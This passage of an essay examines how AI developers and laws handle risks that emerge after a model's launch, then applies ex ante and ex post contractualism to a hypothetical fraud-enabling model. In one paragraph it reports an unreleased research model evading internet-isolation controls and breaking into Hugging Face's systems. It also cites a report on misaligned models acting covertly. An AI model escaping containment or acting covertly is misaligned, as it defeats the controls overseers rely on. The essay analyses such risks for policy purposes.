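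| Developer | What prompts a new assessment after launch | Rule requiring withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds; a check every six months for its most capable models | None |
| Anthropic | A report every three to six months covering all its public models; an extra analysis for some new models | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A later version with meaningfully greater abilities; findings from monitoring after launch | None |

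Anthropic's reviews are the most regular. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, which Anthropic still listed as current at the start of December, each Risk Report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before the report comes out. The report must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. A model that passed this test in January must therefore be assessed again by July, taking into account any new evidence.

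Evidence of misuse doesn't bring the next report forward, however. Anthropic promises an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither condition covers an old model that criminals have found a new use for. The policy doesn't stop Anthropic from acting at once. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment even where it hasn't committed to doing so, but it could keep that promise without pausing.

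OpenAI's arrangement depends more on events. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records its justification and reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If it later has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, it reassesses them and updates its report on the model as appropriate. Its examples of possible triggers are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident. This commitment applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act.

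Two exceptions weaken OpenAI's six-monthly check. The company will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first exception can apply to a model that has become riskier without becoming more capable. In the running example, the model is exactly as capable a year after launch as it was on the first day, but criminals have learned how to use it. OpenAI's event-based rule may apply if the company hears about this, but otherwise the six-monthly check may not lead anyone to look.

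Google DeepMind assesses later versions of a model when they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It may also revise a model's safeguards and the argument that they are adequate if monitoring after launch shows a need.

### Arguments that a system is safe enough

Aviation and nuclear power companies have long had to justify their systems with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A list of passed tests isn't a safety case, because it doesn't explain why passing them shows the system is safe enough.

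Suppose the developer in the running example wants to argue that a hosted release would lead to little additional fraud. It might rest this conclusion on three claims:

1. Without its safeguards, the model would be a good deal of help to swindlers.
2. The safeguards block 95% of requests for such help.
3. Staff find and close most of the accounts that get through within a week.

The first claim explains why the other two matter, and those two show that the risk is small. Each needs its own evidence, such as results from hired testers who tried to get past the safeguards.

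Now suppose that a year later 20% of fraudulent requests are getting through instead of 5%. The second claim is false, so the safety case no longer supports keeping the model up as it is. The claim may have been true at launch until somebody invented a new trick last month, or it may never have been true because the hired testers did their job badly. The safety case fails either way, but the difference matters a great deal in judging whether the developer was careless when it launched the model.

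A developer therefore keeps a safety case valid mostly by monitoring its assumptions. It could run the same test of its safeguards every week and decide in advance how bad a result would have to be to reopen the case. It would also need to decide what happens to the service while staff review the case, because otherwise the model stays available on the basis of an argument that staff no longer trust. OpenAI's record of conditions under which a justification might fail is a start, since it lists at launch some of what to monitor. An open-weight release would need a different argument from the beginning, because people who download a model can run it without the developer's filters or staff.

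Anthropic has moved towards arguments of this kind. It used to list safeguards for future levels of capability, but found the lists too rigid and now describes what a developer should be able to argue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents eight numbered claims about misaligned models, meaning models that might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The numbering helps a reader who rejects the conclusion work out which claim they dispute. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another is that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

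OpenAI is more cautious about using the term "safety case". Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of training on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the paper calls that an aspiration because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that make them harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

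By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Staff then use it outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code. Once the model is public, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on filters, and on investigating misuse afterwards.

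These reviews follow from the definition of a safety case. A model's lack of internet access may be an excellent reason to think it safe in a laboratory, but that reason no longer applies once the model is on sale. Each review covers the model and the safeguards for the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or decline to release a model if the evidence falls short. After release, staff and AI agents search for people misusing the model, and can connect activity across several accounts. If a safeguard fails, the company investigates even if no one was harmed. But it does not hold a third review to decide whether the model can stay on the market.

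### What the law requires after launch

Some of these promises now have legal force, especially in Europe. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These companies must assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

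Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, among other ways, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to monitor their models after launch and to update their reports if their justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI's rule comes from this commitment. Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, including serious harm to property. It is unclear whether a wave of fraud would count as harm to property, but it is more likely to be covered by this wording than by a threshold of $1 billion.

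The Code also commits companies to taking appropriate measures if they find that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable or soon will be. These measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't mention withdrawal, although it serves as the public summary of how the company follows the Code. The Act gives the Commission power to ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore now insist that a company withdraw a model that was acceptable at launch, at least where the company still has some control over it.

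California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing more evidence about AI risks, on which legislators can base later policies. Companies choose how to manage risk, and the state checks what they say about their methods.

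California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a promise in that framework to withdraw a model under stated conditions would be enforceable. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its framework under the Californian law, contains no such promise.

A case from July 2026 shows that California has a high threshold for mandatory incident reporting. During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Californian officials said that this did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The theft of thousands of savings accounts may well not meet it either. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

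New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban in later amendments. The ban would have been a rare legal standard for the release decision itself, rather than for the paperwork around it.

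### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI once tried to plan a release so that later evidence could inform it. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write a convincing paragraph or two on almost any subject. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion.

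OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse of the versions already available and worked with outside researchers on questions such as how easily readers could be fooled. When it released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

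This was better than deciding everything in February, but the evidence was weaker than it may seem. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights, so it couldn't see what people did with their copies. A spammer who used the model competently would have left little trace. The smaller versions also produced worse text, and it is hard to tell from a model too clumsy to be useful to propagandists what they would do with a better one.

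Besides misuse, OpenAI considered how soon others could build a similar model. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, so holding back the original could then prevent much less misuse.

OpenAI could also use what it learned from each stage only to decide on later ones. If it had discovered in June that spammers were making heavy use of the 355-million-parameter version, it could have withheld the next version, but it could not have recalled the one already published. Z.AI's more recent plan for GLM-5.3 was better in this respect, because the early stages came before anyone could download the weights.

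### Approval before launch, objection afterwards

Today's rules require more than a careful launch, but the burden of proof shifts after release. Someone with authority must approve a model before it becomes public, and it then stays public until someone with authority decides to act.

The running example shows how much this can matter. If reports of fraud raised the chance that the model is high-risk from 2% to 5%, the expected value of another year's availability would fall from +5.02 to

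10 − (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 200) = 10 − 10.95 = −0.95.

A developer that went by expected value would not launch the model if it had this evidence beforehand, but the model is already out. OpenAI's rules might require an updated report if the harm were severe enough, and Anthropic's would require the next Risk Report to explain why the benefits still justified the risks. Either company might well restrict the model, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed that a hosted model can be taken offline after launch. Neither company, though, has promised to withdraw a model that it would no longer launch.

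There may be good reasons to treat released models differently from unreleased ones. People build their work around a model once they have it, so they might lose more if it were withdrawn than if it had never been released. Those losses should count in the decision about whether to withdraw a model, but they would have to be large enough to change the outcome. They don't justify changing the default for every model at launch.

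The frameworks contain even less on whether the launch was a mistake. OpenAI may hold a retrospective after an incident, but its purpose is to record lessons and make sure staff follow them up. Other parts of the law, such as product liability, cover compensation for victims. Anthropic comes closest to reopening an old decision. If it starts using certain powerful models internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss whether the decision to do so appears "reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". There is no matching rule for public releases.

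The policy doesn't specify whether the report should assess if the decision was unreasonable when Anthropic made it, or only if the company would decide differently now.

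## Whether complaints rest on people's prospects or on what happens to them

Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain why the benefits of its public models justify the risks. A contractualist would add that a developer should be able to offer its explanation to each affected person, including those who are harmed. Suppose a developer expects its new model to help swindlers steal the savings of about ten people in a country of 50 million, and nobody can tell who they will be. Before the launch, each resident has a one in five million chance of becoming a victim, a risk few people would worry about. Afterwards, about ten people will have lost their savings. Contractualists disagree about whether a complaint against the release should rest on the small chance each person faced beforehand or on the losses that follow.

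*Ex ante contractualism* measures complaints by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so each resident has only a weak complaint about a small risk. *Ex post contractualism* measures complaints by the burdens people end up bearing, so the developer has to justify the release to someone who loses everything, even if no one can yet say who that will be.

Scanlon took the ex post side in *What We Owe to Each Other*, but he later changed his mind and credited Johann Frick's work, as Rüger notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). Not all contractualists have followed him. Rüger's 2025 survey, *Contractualism and Risk*, still presents ex ante and ex post contractualism as the two main opposing approaches and introduces objections to both.

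### One mine and a hundred labourers

In 1998 Sophia Reibetanz Moreau defended the ex post approach with an example that *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) quotes in full. Just after a war, villagers know that a nearby field contains an unexploded mine, but not where it is. A hundred labourers are about to till the field. The mine is certain to injure one of them, and only one, because they will work far apart. Only one villager has the equipment and skill to remove the mine, but she is weak and the weather is terrible, so she will certainly catch pneumonia if she goes out. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

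Let the pneumonia count for 10 and the injury for 100. Each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, so on the ex ante view each one's complaint against her staying in bed is

0.01 × 100 = 1.

Her complaint against having to go out is 10. Contractualists don't let the labourers pool their complaints, so she may stay in bed. Most people would find this conclusion hard to accept. The ex post view avoids it because one of the labourers will suffer an injury worth 100, and that person's complaint easily outweighs a case of pneumonia.

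Reibetanz Moreau argues that the labourer's identity is morally irrelevant. Suppose a child reports that the mine is under Tomas's plot. On the ex ante view, Tomas's complaint rises from 1 to 100, although his injury would be no worse than the one everyone already expected.

Defenders of the ex ante view can answer this case by treating it as an easy rescue, as James (2012) suggests in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. The villager ought to help because each labourer faces a substantial danger and she faces only a mild illness, and this reasoning doesn't require discounting the injury by its 1% probability. That is plausible for a 1% risk of a terrible injury, but it would be much less plausible for a risk of one in five million.

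Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks the puzzle arises because contractualists ask people to agree on a rule when the villager already knows her fate but the labourers don't yet know theirs. Suppose instead that all 101 people chose a rule before learning which of them would own the equipment. With an equal chance of being in each position, each would expect to lose 10/101 (about 0.1) if the rule required removing the mine and 100/101 (about 1) if it didn't, so everyone would choose removal. But people choosing this way are just minimising total expected harm, as a utilitarian would. Fried thinks contractualists will find it hard to avoid reasoning the same way.

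### A million children and two vaccines

Frick's best example makes the ex post view look much worse. A virus will kill a million young children unless they get a vaccine, and only one of two vaccines can be produced. Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one leg of each child. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, because it sometimes doesn't work at all. Since the children's outcomes are independent, about a thousand will die under Vaccine 2, and the probability that they all survive is a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros.

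For illustration, Rüger puts life in full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0.

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's expected value | 8 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 |
| What the worst-off child ends up with | 8 | 0 |
| Strongest ex post complaint | 2 (8 instead of 10) | 8 (0 instead of 8) |

The ex ante view favours Vaccine 2 because it gives every child better prospects. The ex post view favours Vaccine 1, although choosing it would leave a million children on crutches to prevent a thousand deaths. Suikkanen thinks this is the wrong answer, because people generally think it acceptable to immunise children against serious but non-fatal diseases even when the vaccine will kill a few.

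Frick argues for Vaccine 2 by starting with one child. If only Ann were ill, a doctor who cared only about her interests would give her Vaccine 2. If a second child fell ill in exactly the same way, treating him would take nothing from Ann, so the doctor should give him Vaccine 2 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each further child, up to a million. The children's prospects never conflict. This supports the *ex ante Pareto* principle, the principle that we should choose an option if it has the best expected result for every person. The doctor could truthfully tell even the parents of a child who died that Vaccine 2 had given that child better prospects.

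The ex ante view still differs from utilitarianism. Frick also considers Vaccine 3, which leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors know. The total expected well-being is the same as with Vaccine 2, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to the other. But with Vaccine 3 each of those 1,000 children is certain to die, and so has a complaint of 8 against it. An ex ante contractualist would therefore choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, even though they would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1.

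Philosophers call the named children *identified victims* and the unknown children who die with Vaccine 2 *statistical victims*. The ex post view treats them alike, which Frick thinks is a weakness. He says that with Vaccine 2 the doctors know that someone will die, but with Vaccine 3 there is a particular child they know will die.

### Planes, bridges and county lines

The vaccine example illustrates a more general objection that the ex post view forbids too much. Fried argues that if people could foresee how each rule would turn out for them, somebody would veto almost every rule. A worker who foresaw dying while building a bridge would reject the rule that allowed construction to start. She calls the result "moral gridlock", a phrase she borrows from the economist and philosopher John Broome.

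Large populations make gridlock almost unavoidable. If a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million, each recipient can reasonably ignore the danger, but ten million vaccinations will kill about ten people. Fried points out that these are two descriptions of the same facts. It would be odd for the vaccine to be acceptable under one and not the other.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) imagines a pollutant in California's groundwater that will cause each of the state's forty million residents to lose a little finger. A chemical would neutralise it, but would give each resident an independent one in forty million chance of dying. If the whole state uses the chemical, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. If Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, uses it, the chance that anyone there dies is only about 1%. An ex post contractualist who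 discounts the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be a victim might therefore let every county use the chemical but forbid the state to do so, although each resident would face the same risk either way. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could make an unacceptable release acceptable by launching in one small town at a time.

Defenders of the ex post view can reply that banning useful activities also hurts people. Without planes, some patients would die waiting for organs. Both sides would then have equally strong complaints, and Scanlon allows us to break such ties by counting the people on each side. This reply works best for activities that save lives. It doesn't help with Frick's vaccines, because Vaccine 1 saves everybody.

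Scanlon himself replied in 1998 that people may carry on with risky activities if they take reasonable precautions, since a stricter rule would be too confining. He thought builders could put up transmission towers to improve television reception even if some workers would probably suffer as badly as the man receiving electric shocks in his other example. Fried objects that people can always avoid a risk by giving up the activity, so they still have to decide whether a precaution is worth what they would have to give up for it. For the towers, this means comparing slightly better television for millions with grave injuries to a few, a comparison contractualists were hoping to avoid.

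### Twenty-six glass boxes

The objections to the ex ante view start from the thought behind Unexploded Mine, that a victim's complaint shouldn't shrink because nobody knows who the victim is. (Scanlon's original worry was different. He thought the view would allow rules that pick people by lot for painful medical experiments, which Frick tries to prevent by requiring each step of a policy to be justifiable when it is taken.)

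Rüger imagines a villain who has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes. Twenty-five boxes are made of very thick glass, and the last, which holds a hostage named Zeta, is made of ordinary glass. A bystander must choose where the villain shoots. If the villain shoots at the last box, Zeta dies. If he shoots at the other twenty-five, the glass stops the bullets, but the splinters permanently disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If the bystander refuses to choose, everyone dies. Contractualists of both kinds would protect Zeta, because none of the others stands to lose nearly as much.

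Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither the bystander nor the hostages know who is in the last one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. If the villain shoots at the thick boxes, each hostage's expected value is

(1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52.

If he shoots at the last box, it is

(1/26 × 0) + (25/26 × 10) ≈ 9.62.

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the last box, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires the bystander to choose that box. On this principle, painting the boxes makes it right to have someone killed so that twenty-five others can avoid some scars.

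The ex ante view's verdict also depends on the number of hostages. With sixteen hostages, each would have better prospects if the villain shot at the thick boxes. With twenty-one, the options would be equal, and with more, the ex ante view would favour killing the person in the last box. Yet adding boxes makes nobody's scars worse. Rüger regards this as the kind of adding up across people that contractualists set out to avoid.

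Frick calls it counting the numbers without aggregating, and an ex ante contractualist could accept the result. This is less callous than it sounds, because all twenty-six hostages would have reason to ask for the shot at the last box if the bystander could ask them before anyone looked inside the boxes. Even so, it is uncomfortable that the bystander would have to reverse that choice if someone scraped off enough paint to see Zeta.

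Frick limits how much ignorance can excuse. He considers a vaccine that will certainly fail some children, where an expensive test could show which ones. He thinks doctors may give the vaccine without testing if the test would cost more than anyone can reasonably expect them to spend. So a developer could not weaken its victims' complaints by refusing to do a cheap study of who they were likely to be.

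Rüger replies with a version in which doctors have done the tests, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. On Frick's view, the vaccine is impermissible before the failure, permissible after it, and would be impermissible again if someone recovered the files.

The ex ante view has a further problem when a known person competes with many unknown ones. Frick imagines a miner, Gareth, trapped underground. The mine's owners can spend all their money on rescuing him, or let him die and spend it on safety, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners and so save two lives in expectation. Gareth faces almost certain death and each of the others only an extra 2% risk, so an ex ante contractualist would rescue Gareth. Many people would agree. But because the contractualist compares Gareth with one other miner at a time, they would still rescue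 him if there were a million others, even though the safety work would then be expected to save about 20,000 lives.

Frick admits that this goes too far and concludes that contractualism must be supplemented with other moral principles, such as concern for general well-being. Rüger points out that an ex post contractualist could appeal to the same principles in the vaccine case. Concern for general well-being doesn't help Frick with the opaque boxes, because a utilitarian would also have the villain shoot at the last box.

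### "Ex post" does not mean "with hindsight"

Fried distinguishes what people know about the outcome from when they are asked to agree. In the ex post view, people assess a rule *before* anyone acts on it, but as if they already knew how it would affect them. Ex post contractualists therefore don't wait to see who gets hurt before judging an act wrong, so their view does not obviously support the claim that reports of fraud can show a release to have been wrong all along.

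Steuwer asks what it could mean for a theory about decisions under uncertainty to be concerned with outcomes. In the easiest cases, the person deciding knows how the harms will be distributed but not who will suffer them. The villager knows that one labourer will be injured, so she can consider that labourer's complaint while she is still in bed. A developer expecting ten frauds can consider what it is like to lose one's savings before it launches. When newspapers name the ten victims a year later, they identify who has these complaints, which the developer should already have considered.

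Suppose instead that no reasonable inquiry could have revealed any danger of fraud. The developer then had no reason at launch to anticipate a complaint from a victim. The ex post view alone doesn't imply that the release was wrong. A critic would also have to claim that rightness depends on all the facts rather than on the evidence.

Some philosophers do seem to combine the two claims. James describes an ex post version on which people may rely on their evidence when deciding, but facts independent of that evidence settle whether they did the right thing. He reads Parfit's contractualism as concerned with actual outcomes. Fried agrees with Elizabeth Ashford that Scanlon's original theory was committed to judging principles by their actual effects on particular people. On this reading, the ex post view makes wrongness depend on consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Someone who finds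 that unattractive can still hold that a foreseeable victim's complaint should count in full. James adds that an ex ante contractualist has to deny that luck can affect whether an act was wrong.

Most real cases fall between certain harm and unforeseeable harm. In the running example, the model has a 2% chance of being high-risk. Reibetanz Moreau holds that the victim's complaint counts in full if someone is sure to be harmed. If it is possible that nobody will be harmed, the complaint is weaker the less likely the harm is. Steuwer shows that this distinction can depend on a remote possibility. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. One of them is sure to be harmed unless the coin lands on its edge. That remote possibility can't make the difference between a full complaint and a heavily discounted one.

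Ex post contractualists do better to give a possible victim's complaint more weight the more likely it is that there will be such a victim. Rüger applies this to Gareth's case, where the expected number of deaths among the other 100 miners is two, but the chance that at least two of them will die is only about 60%. An ex post contractualist therefore needn't reason as if two deaths were certain. The same approach would let a developer give some weight to the victims of a high-risk model without assuming that its model is high-risk. The release still wouldn't be easy to justify, because even a low-risk model leads to some misuse, and somebody will almost certainly have a complaint about it.

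### The doomed and the luckless

Steuwer's *objective ex ante contractualism* tries to keep the ex ante approach without making who dies depend on something as trivial as a coat of paint. On this account, the deciding factor is whether anything has already settled who the victim will be.

Suppose a government can stop a deadly pathogen in either of two ways. One will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose his leg. The other will spread dust over California, where it will kill exactly one of forty million people, the one with a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is. Frick thinks the government should spread the dust, because each Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying. Steuwer disagrees, arguing that "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to a particular living person, whose chance of dying from the dust is 100% and whose complaint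 outweighs Bob's.

A variant of the case replaces the dust with a giant roulette wheel that, when spun, releases a ball and kills one Californian at random. If the wheel is truly indeterministic, nothing yet settles whom it will kill, and no one's chance of dying is more than one in forty million. Steuwer would therefore let the government spin the wheel to spare Bob's leg. An ex post contractualist would not, because spinning it is certain to kill one Californian.

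Steuwer calls the person with the predisposition *doomed* and whoever the ball hits merely *luckless*. The difference matters because people who lose a fair lottery can be told that they might have won, which isn't true of people who never had a chance. Steuwer also argues that contractualists owe a justification to each person. Before the wheel stops, the government can't address one to "whoever will die", because the phrase doesn't pick out anyone.

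This account handles the opaque boxes well. A hostage is already in the last box, whether or not anyone can see inside, so the bystander must protect that hostage. In the minefield, the answer may depend on whether it is already settled which labourer will dig where.

But on this account, whether a risk can be justified depends heavily on how the harm comes about. Steuwer accepts that a vaccine with rare fatal side effects may be harder to justify if they come from a genetic predisposition than if they come from a random mutation, even if the same number of people die. A developer would have to draw a similar distinction for fraud. If its model can defeat the identity checks on a particular set of bank accounts, and criminals are certain to use it against them, the owners are close to doomed, whereas the victims are closer to luckless if criminals use it to write messages to phone numbers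 chosen at random.

It is also unclear how often anyone is merely luckless. Rüger doubts whether objective probabilities exist. If earlier events already settled everything that happens, every eventual victim is doomed, and Steuwer's account would give much the same answers as the ex post view.

Steuwer presses a separate objection to the ex post view by comparing three ways of putting Californians at risk:

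| Method | What might happen | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | It kills exactly one person | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | Each resident has a separate 1 in 40 million chance of being shot | About 63% | 1 |
| Gas | It kills everybody or nobody | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

If each death matters equally, however many others die, then an ex post contractualist should treat all three alike. But an ex post contractualist who discounts the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anyone dies will find the wheel very hard to justify and the gas very easy. This would be awkward for AI developers, whose safety frameworks concentrate on unlikely catastrophes, because a steady trickle of near-certain frauds could weigh more than a tiny chance of a disaster with the same expected loss.

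Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, replies that contractualists shouldn't want to treat equal expected losses alike. In the paper's example, someone must either fire once at a person in front of them, using a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain nobody who is owed one. Zameska concludes that the choice should be to destroy the box.

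The reply gives ex post contractualists a principled reason to reject Steuwer's demand, but Zameska accepts that the argument seems to favour destroying the box even if there is a one in six chance that the box contains a hundred people. Zameska attributes this to contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints, which will not reassure anyone who already found that refusal doubtful.

### Complaining about the harm and the risk

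Suikkanen's solution is to let people complain about both the risks they had to live with and the harms they actually suffer. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the danger. If the gun does fire, Smith has complaints about both the danger and being killed. Suikkanen calls this view *risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism*. Actual harms count in full, and contractualists can add the complaint about risk to the complaint about harm because both belong to the same person.

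In Frick's example, a child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 can complain about dying and about having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A child who receives Vaccine 1 can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced a 100% risk of paralysis. If complaints about risk are weighty enough, the complaint against Vaccine 1 is stronger, and Vaccine 2 is the better choice on this view, without discounting anybody's death.

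Suikkanen doesn't say exactly how weighty complaints about risk should be. Suppose, for illustration, that a complaint about risk equals the expected harm multiplied by some weight *w*. On Rüger's values, the complaint against Vaccine 1 is 2 + 2*w*, and the complaint against Vaccine 2 is 8 + 0.008*w*. The first is stronger only if *w* is more than about 3. But with a weight that high, if Jones shot Smith with a fully loaded gun, Smith's complaint about the risk of death would be more than three times as strong as his complaint about death itself. Suikkanen expects the complaint about risk to be much weaker than the complaint about death in Russian roulette, so a more complicated formula would be needed.

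Suikkanen notes that every opinion about when to favour the larger group matches some version of the view, and counts this as an advantage. This flexibility protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means that a developer can't use the view to decide what to do until someone has settled how much weight a risk should get. The obvious way to settle that is to consult the same judgments the view was supposed to explain.

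### Ten strangers

The developer that expects ten frauds among 50 million people can now compare these views. Suppose that losing one's savings counts for 10,000 and that, without the model, each user would lose a convenience worth 1. The risk to each resident is worth

10,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.002.

| View | Strongest complaint against releasing | Verdict if users would lose only a convenience |
|---|---|---|
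| Ex ante (Frick) | 0.002, for a small risk | Release |
| Ex post (Reibetanz Moreau) | 10,000, for lost savings | Withhold |
| Objective ex ante (Steuwer) | Up to 10,000 if something already settles who the victims are; about 0.002 if not | Depends on how the fraud works |
| Risk-acknowledging (Suikkanen) | 10,000 for lost savings, plus a little for the risk | Withhold, unless risks weigh enormously |

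On the formula used for the vaccines, *w* would have to be about 10,000 for Suikkanen's view to permit the release. A weight of 4 would allow Vaccine 2 but is far too low to allow the release. This may count in the view's favour, since risking a child's life to save the use of a leg is very different from risking strangers' savings for a convenience.

The ex post verdict could be different if withholding the model would deprive somebody of something as important as their savings, such as a diagnosis. A developer who takes the ex post view therefore has to look for the people who would suffer most if the model were released and those who would suffer most if it were withheld. Average effects are much less useful for this decision.

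The ex ante verdict doesn't follow from the Pareto principle alone. A resident who never uses the model gets the risk without the convenience, so the release doesn't improve everyone's prospects. An ex ante contractualist has to compare the strongest complaints on each side, and here the convenience, worth 1, outweighs the risk, worth 0.002. Even if that makes the release permissible, the victims may have a claim to compensation. Endörfer (2025) considers this possibility in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*.

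But the figure of 0.002 assumes that the risk is spread evenly. Suppose that all ten victims will come from 10,000 elderly customers of one bank, whose telephone checks the model happens to be good at defeating. Each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their savings, which is worth

10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10.

That is ten times what any user would lose if the developer withheld the model, so the ex ante view now forbids the release too, at least until the developer or the bank has fixed the problem. The total expected harm hasn't changed, so a utilitarian would still release the model. Fried grants that ex ante contractualists can differ from utilitarians when risks are uneven, but thinks people seldom have the information to act on that difference. A developer might have that information, or could get it by studying how criminals choose their targets.

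## The demand that a policy be acceptable at every step

A developer may learn only after launch who its model will harm. On the ex ante view, those people's complaints then become much stronger, even though the model hasn't changed. So a policy that nobody could object to in January may face strong objections from ten people in June.

Scanlon worried about a rule that picks a few people by lot and forces them to undergo painful medical experiments, which lead to treatments anyone might need. As Suikkanen explains, before the draw each person will probably benefit from the rule and probably won't be picked, so on the ex ante view nobody seems to have a reason to reject it. Yet hardly anyone thinks such experiments are right.

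Suppose officials pick ten people out of a million, the experiments cost each of the ten 10,000 units, and the treatments are worth 1 unit to everyone. Before the draw, each person's prospects are

1 − (10 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10,000 = 1 − 0.1 = +0.9.

Everyone can expect to gain, including the ten people whom the officials will later drag into the laboratory.

### Judging each action when someone performs it

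Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, keeps the ex ante view but adds a requirement, the *decomposition test*. Many policies consist of several voluntary actions performed at different times. A policy passes the test only if each action is justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it.

The officials adopt the rule, draw ten names and then experiment on the ten. The first two steps pass the test because each person's complaint about the risk is worth only 0.1, while each would lose a benefit worth 1 if the officials stopped. But once the names are drawn, each of the ten has a complaint worth 10,000 against the experiments, and nobody else would lose more than 1 if the officials let the ten go. The experiments therefore fail the test, and so does the policy that includes them.

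The test is based on the idea that good odds can justify a gamble only until the outcome is known. An official might tell one of the ten, "You had a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of escaping this." That would be true, and it would explain why the draw was fair, but it wouldn't explain why the official should go on when they could still let the person go.

The test does not give a veto to everyone who loses a lottery. Steuwer mentions the Vietnam War draft lottery as a standard example of sharing a burden. A conscript has a strong complaint about being sent to fight, but if an invading army would otherwise kill many civilians, those civilians have equally strong complaints against letting the conscript go home. Whether a draft passes the test therefore depends on what would happen without it. The experiments fail because so little would happen to anyone else without them.

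### Ten names after the launch

Now suppose that a million people use a new hosted model. At launch, each faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of a grave harm, such as losing everything they own to fraud. Let the harm again count for 10,000 and the model's benefit to each person for 1, so that each person's prospects are +0.9, as they were before the draw. Six months later, investigators identify the ten people whom criminals will ruin if the model stays available. The criminals haven't reached any of them yet.

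| Action | Strongest complaint against it | Strongest complaint against the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Launching | 0.1, for a small risk | 1, for losing the benefit |
| Continuing after the ten are known | 10,000, for near-certain ruin | At most 1, for losing the rest of the benefit |

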